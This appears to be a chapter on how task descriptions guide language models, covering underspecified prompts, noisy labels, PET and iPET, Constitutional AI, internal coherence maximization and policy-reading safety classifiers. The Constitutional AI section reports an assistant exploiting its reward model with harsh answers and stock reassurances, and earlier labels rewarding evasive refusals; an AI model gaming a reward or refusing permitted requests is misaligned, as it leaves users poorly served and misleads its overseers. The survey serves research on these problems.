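Users have expectations for open-ended tasks that they don't write down. A company may instruct a travel adviser model to be friendly and not make bookings. If a customer then asks for a week in China in July, those instructions don't specify whether the answer should cover visas or the weather. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call this underspecification, meaning that a prompt omits essential requirements and so allows several valid but inconsistent responses.

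Researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and omitted the other ten. Programs and language models then checked every response against all 20, and the language models' judgments agreed with people's 95.6% of the time.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 often met requirements that were left unstated. In 41.1% of cases, they met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about bad weather. On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when it was omitted.

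The guesses were also unstable. When a model was updated, performance fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that was easy to skim. A developer who had never asked for skimmable text would have had little reason to check for it.

Stating every requirement creates a different problem, because models follow each one less reliably when the list is long. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. Yang and colleagues then used a search procedure to choose which of 20 requirements to state to Llama 3.3, and scored the output on all 20. The procedure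 left out about half. The share of requirements met rose from 83.5% to 92.2% for product descriptions but by less than two percentage points for the other two tasks, where the main benefit was a shorter prompt. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

Adding a single rule can also make a prompt worse. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) describes a prompt for deciding whether two shop listings are for the same product. The experimenters added an instruction to prioritize exact model codes and tested it on 67 pairs that the model had got wrong and 50 others. The new prompt looked better on this sample, but on all 2,194 pairs F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.914, mainly because the model missed more true matches. The rule was reasonable for the errors that inspired it, but the original prompt had already handled most other pairs well.

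### Mistakes in the human labels

Some answers counted as a model's errors are correct. GoLLIE labeled years as times, following the guidelines for one of its test sets, but the annotators had not, and the model's F1 for that label was 3.5. Among the 4,710 training articles on protests, Mishra and colleagues found 40 texts that appeared more than once with conflicting labels, and no system can match both labels.

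Halterman and Keith looked for such mistakes by rereading 136 texts alongside Mistral-7B's answers and the human labels. They judged the human label wrong for about 11 texts, or 8%. They attributed many more errors to the model, about 43 to misreading or faulty reasoning and about 29 to failing to give a valid label. The check was small, and the two researchers could see which answer came from the model. A stronger test would have several people relabel the disputed texts without knowing where either answer came from.

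Random mistakes in the test labels can't explain why trained models do better than zero-shot ones, because they affect both. Suppose that a task has two labels and that a share e of the test labels are wrong at random. A system whose true accuracy is a will then have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

Random labeling mistakes make a trained system's advantage over a zero-shot model look smaller than it is. In an invented example, if their true accuracies are 95% and 85% and 8% of the test labels are wrong, their measured accuracies are 87.8% and 79.4%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.4.

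Consistent mistakes have the opposite effect. If annotators always leave years unlabelled, a trained model learns to do the same and gains points over a zero-shot model that follows the written guideline. The possibly unusual use of "joy" in GoEmotions would also favour trained models. This advantage matters to someone extending an existing dataset, who needs a model to reproduce the annotators' habits, including the odd ones. The simplest way to convey those habits is to show examples. But someone who wants years labelled as times is better off with the model that scored 3.5.

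## Using descriptions to label data and train models

Someone with thousands of unlabeled restaurant reviews can use a task description and supervised training together. A model that follows the description can label the reviews, and a classifier can then train on those labels. Schick and Schütze developed an influential version of this idea in 2020 called pattern-exploiting training (PET), where "pattern" is their word for a template.

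### Pattern-exploiting training

PET also uses a few labelled examples, if the user has them. It has four steps:

1. Researchers write several templates for the task and choose the label words. For Yelp reviews they wrote four, such as "Just ___!" before the review.
2. For each template, they fine-tune separate copies of a blank-filling model on the labelled examples, which makes the right label word more probable than the others.
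3. The fine-tuned models label a large set of unlabelled texts. The researchers average the models' scores, giving more weight to templates that did well before training, and turn the averages into probabilities. These are soft labels, so a review might be 60% four stars and 30% five stars.
4. A fresh copy of the pretrained model, with an ordinary output layer, trains on the soft labels. This final classifier needs no template.

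To avoid overconfident soft labels, the researchers halve the scores before applying softmax. With invented scores of 4 and 2, the probabilities become 73% and 27% instead of 88% and 12%. In the second step, they keep training the models to fill in ordinary blanks, because fine-tuning on ten examples can destroy what a model learned in pretraining. This extra training helped greatly with ten examples but much less with more.

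Some templates work poorly, and the wrong labels they produce end up in the final training set. The iterative version, iPET, therefore trains several generations of models. For each model, a random quarter of the other models labels a new training set, favouring texts they label with high confidence. The training sets grow fivefold with each generation until they have at least 1,000 examples. To start without labels, iPET uses the templates with models not yet trained on the task and picks ten texts, spread evenly over the classes, from those with the highest scores.

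The table shows the percentage of correct answers for RoBERTa-large on Yelp's five-star ratings and on MNLI, the three-way test of whether one text implies another. Guessing would give 20% on Yelp and 33% on MNLI.

| Method | Labelled examples | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates alone, average | 0 | 33.8 | 39.1 |
| Templates alone, best | 0 | 40.8 | 43.8 |
| iPET | 0 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| Supervised training | 10 | 21.1 | 34.2 |
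| iPET | 10 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Supervised training | 100 | 53.0 | 47.9 |
| iPET | 100 | 62.9 | 78.4 |
| Supervised training | 1,000 | 63.0 | 73.1 |
| PET | 1,000 | 64.8 | 85.3 |

Without any labels, iPET beat the best template by 16 points on Yelp and 10 on MNLI. On Yelp it came within about six points of supervised training on 1,000 reviews. On MNLI it was almost 20 points behind supervised training on 1,000 examples, but with 100 labels it overtook that score. The supervised score of 73.1 leaves out one of three runs, which had failed to learn the task. iPET did worse on MNLI with ten labels than with none, perhaps because the ten texts it selected itself were easier than the ten labelled pairs, which were not selected for being easy.

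Schick and Schütze made their unlabelled data by taking 10,000 texts from each class and removing the labels, so their 50,000 Yelp reviews had equal numbers of every rating. Someone who started with unlabelled reviews could not balance them this way. The extra text alone does not explain PET's advantage. RoBERTa improved when they pretrained it further on Yelp text before supervised training, but it still did clearly worse than PET.

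For some tasks even unlabelled examples are hard to collect, because someone has to pair each question with a suitable passage. In *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training*, Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021) used no unlabelled examples. Instead, they extracted more training signal from each labelled example, for instance by also training their models to predict words of the input from the label. With 32 labelled examples per SuperGLUE task, their models averaged 76.0, compared with 75.4 for iPET, which also used about 9,000 unlabelled examples per task. However, Tam and colleagues used the full development sets to decide when to stop training, so they relied on more than 32 labelled examples per task.

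### How a classifier can outperform its labeller

Combining templates helps because they make different mistakes. With ten labeled examples on Yelp, the fine-tuned models for single templates scored between 39.6% and 52.4%. All of them together scored 51.7%, and the final classifier scored 52.9%. The final classifier is only slightly better than the best single template, but the user doesn't have to find out which template is best.

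Training a classifier on many labelled texts can also correct the labeller's mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 unlabelled reviews contain the phrase "never going back" and all of them are negative. The labeller calls 70% of them negative and gets the rest wrong for reasons unrelated to the phrase. A classifier that can't predict those mistakes will learn that the phrase usually goes with a negative label, and may classify all 1,000 reviews correctly even though 300 of its training labels were wrong.

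The same process can also reinforce errors. If the labeller takes "cheap and cheerful" for criticism 70% of the time, the classifier may learn to take it for criticism every time. If that classifier then labels the next training set, the mistake will be more consistent, and no one will be able to detect it from the labels alone. This is why iPET enlarges its training sets gradually. When Schick and Schütze skipped two generations on news stories and Yahoo questions, accuracy fell, probably because the early models had labelled too many texts wrongly.

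Favouring confident labels helps only when confidence correlates with accuracy, which it did not for Jev on hate speech. A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about self-training. It proves that a model can improve without outside feedback if the pretrained model already approximates the process that produced the data well.

### Constitutional AI

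Anthropic applied the idea to training chatbots. OpenAI had paid contractors to rank InstructGPT's responses, but *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgements about harm with those of a model guided by 16 written principles. The method started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and had two stages.

In the first stage, the assistant answered prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The researchers then told it to criticise its answer in light of a principle and rewrite it, repeating this up to four times per prompt. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

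In the second stage, this new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, a randomly chosen principle, and the answers as options A and B. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's probabilities for "A" and "B" became a soft label, so this step is label scoring with the principle as the task description. About 183,000 of these comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness trained a reward model, which then guided reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT.

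Soft labels, which record the feedback model's probability for each response, worked much better than labels that record only which response it preferred. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant trained on them gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

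Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison favoured the new method because the instructions to workers had changed. The workers who produced the older labels had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", while those who compared the finished assistants were told to prefer a harmless answer that explained the assistant's objection. Written principles do have an advantage here, because a developer can reword one in a minute, while tens of thousands of existing labels would still reflect the old preference.

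Too much training led the assistant to exploit the reward model. It became overly harsh, or included stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most answers to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the researchers judged this only by reading the answers.

### Labels that fit together

The feedback model in Constitutional AI judges each pair of answers separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead looked for a whole set of labels that a pretrained model finds consistent. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a set of labelled examples D the score

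U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − I(D).

The sum is high if the model can predict each label yᵢ from its input xᵢ and all the other examples with their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem that are both labelled "true". α sets the balance between the sum and I(D). Without I(D), the search could get a good score by giving every example the same label.

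Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, puts the labelled ones in the prompt, and adds the label that the model finds most probable.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and picks the one with the highest score.
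4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on. Accepting some bad changes early prevents the search from getting stuck.

The search can return to examples it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. Afterwards, the model trains on the labels. The next table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 base models at judging solutions to word problems (GSM8K), answers to questions about misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and which of two chatbot responses is better (Alpaca):

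| Task | Zero-shot prompt | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on correct labels | Trained on crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 | – |
| TruthfulQA | about 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 | – |
| Alpaca | about 50 | 68.0 | – | 65.5 |

On a fourth task, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote, ICM reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for correct labels and about 60% for human annotators. ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task more closely.

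These results need several qualifications, most of them from a follow-up that Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong. The original prompts ended in a stray space, which may have lowered the zero-shot scores. On TruthfulQA, the consistency check used the correct labels to decide which answers had to agree, so that result relied on human labels. The follow-up team also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

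Much simpler methods did nearly as well. Putting examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels. Using the model's own predictions as examples for the next round, with a consistency check, closed 83–100% of it. So the models mostly needed help to recognise the task, as GPT-3 often had. But correct labels can also teach a model something new, and they do this much better than the model's own labels. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten points, while the label-free methods Shrivastava and colleagues tried either gained less (usually nothing) or collapsed.

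Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM had to fail. The labels ranked poems that mentioned the sun as better, but the prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. A prompt that stated the criterion might have solved the problem.

Stating the criterion in a prompt does not always make a method follow it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods on political statements that could be sorted by truth or by political leaning, with a prompt that specified which to use. Most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt specified truth. No method tested was reliable on such data, on sets where nearly all the examples belonged to one class, or on sets that included questions without a right answer. The researchers tested a method related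 to ICM that needs less compute, but not ICM itself.

ICM has also helped to train a chatbot. Wen and colleagues used a variant designed for large datasets to label 5,000 pairs of responses, using the description "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, though it was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model gave the scores, so the result doesn't show that people would like the two assistants equally.

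### Classifiers that read the policy

In all these methods, the description affects the final model only through its training, so a new rule means new labels and more training. A policy-based classifier instead takes the rule as input each time it classifies a text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models of this kind, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. A developer supplies a policy, such as a forum's rules on cheating in video games, and a text to check. The model reasons about the policy and then classifies the text. An ordinary safety classifier does not receive the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples.

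OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to label each text correctly under several policies at once. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b succeeded on 46.3% of texts, the much more general gpt-5-thinking on 43.2%, and the model that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was built from on 32.5%. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based the gpt-oss-safeguard models, succeeded on 52.2%.

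OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, but gives no scores to show by how much. The claim fits Šuppa and Kopčan's finding that trained systems usually beat Jev. Reading a policy is also slow. In some product launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning, and in areas such as biology it uses small classifiers to decide which texts Safety Reasoner should check.

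Several more policy-based classifiers appeared in 2026. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) replaced most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps. Its four-billion-weight model averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times as fast as a reasoning model of the same size. A model of that size in *AdaGuard* (2026) was 89.3% accurate on one test of user-written policies but 71.8% accurate on another, DynaBench. *RePolicy* (2026) lists IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 as another example.

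Long policies remain difficult even for much larger models. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, paired 1,000 conversations with policies of three kinds. The simplest had about 16 separate rules. Others added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed their rules through invented concepts. The table shows how often a model named exactly the rules that a conversation broke:

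| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This measure is strict, since a model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right only 52% of the time. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, because language models wrote the policies and voted on the correct answers, and people checked a sample. Checking one rule at a time helped the smaller model greatly once there were exceptions, partly because the researchers had already matched each rule with the relevant parts of the policy. OpenAI has since released stronger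 models than GPT-5.5, and these may do better.

### What people still provide

None of these methods removes people from the process, but they need different things from them:

| Method | What people provide |
|---|---|
| PET and iPET | Templates, label words and unlabelled texts; for PET, also a few labels |
| Constitutional AI | Principles, sample critiques and judgements, many of the provocative prompts, and comparisons of helpfulness |
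| ICM | A task description, unlabelled examples and a rule for spotting contradictions |
| Policy-based classifiers | A policy for each use; for Safety Reasoner, also expert judgements during training |

Someone also has to decide whether the rule is good. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and thought a wider group of people should develop such principles in future. Wen and colleagues add that people would still need to check whether a model interprets a principle as intended.

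### Checking whether a model applies the rule

Reading the model's explanation is not a sufficient check. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that don't reflect the policy in the prompt.

Changing the policy is a better test. Li and colleagues took texts that broke a policy and deleted only the rules each text broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B gave the new verdict 64% of the time, or 82% with reasoning. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to enforce user-written policies, gave it only 36% of the time, often still flagging texts under the deleted rules. Anyone repeating this test should count only the texts that the model originally flagged, because a model that calls everything safe would otherwise pass.

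The researchers also shuffled the rules, which should have made no difference. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, but Qwen3-4B with reasoning was hardly affected. Unlike the deletion test, shuffling requires no labels, since any changed verdict shows that the order affected the model.

Developers can base further test cases on common errors. Zhang and colleagues found that models matched keywords without accounting for who had said something or whether the speaker had denied it. The models also applied an exception because of one phrase, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out. To test for such errors, a developer can write pairs of texts that share keywords but differ in whether they break the rule. "I never even looked at the prices" and "The prices made me wince" would be such a pair for the price question, once the developer has decided whether the first counts.

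Invented test cases can miss mistakes that nobody thought of, so people should also label a random sample of real texts. If a model misapplies a rule in 2% of cases, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of these mistakes. The sample has to include texts that the model didn't flag, or it won't include any violations that the model missed. If another classifier is trained on the model's labels, people should check it separately, because it may regularly make a mistake that the model made only occasionally.
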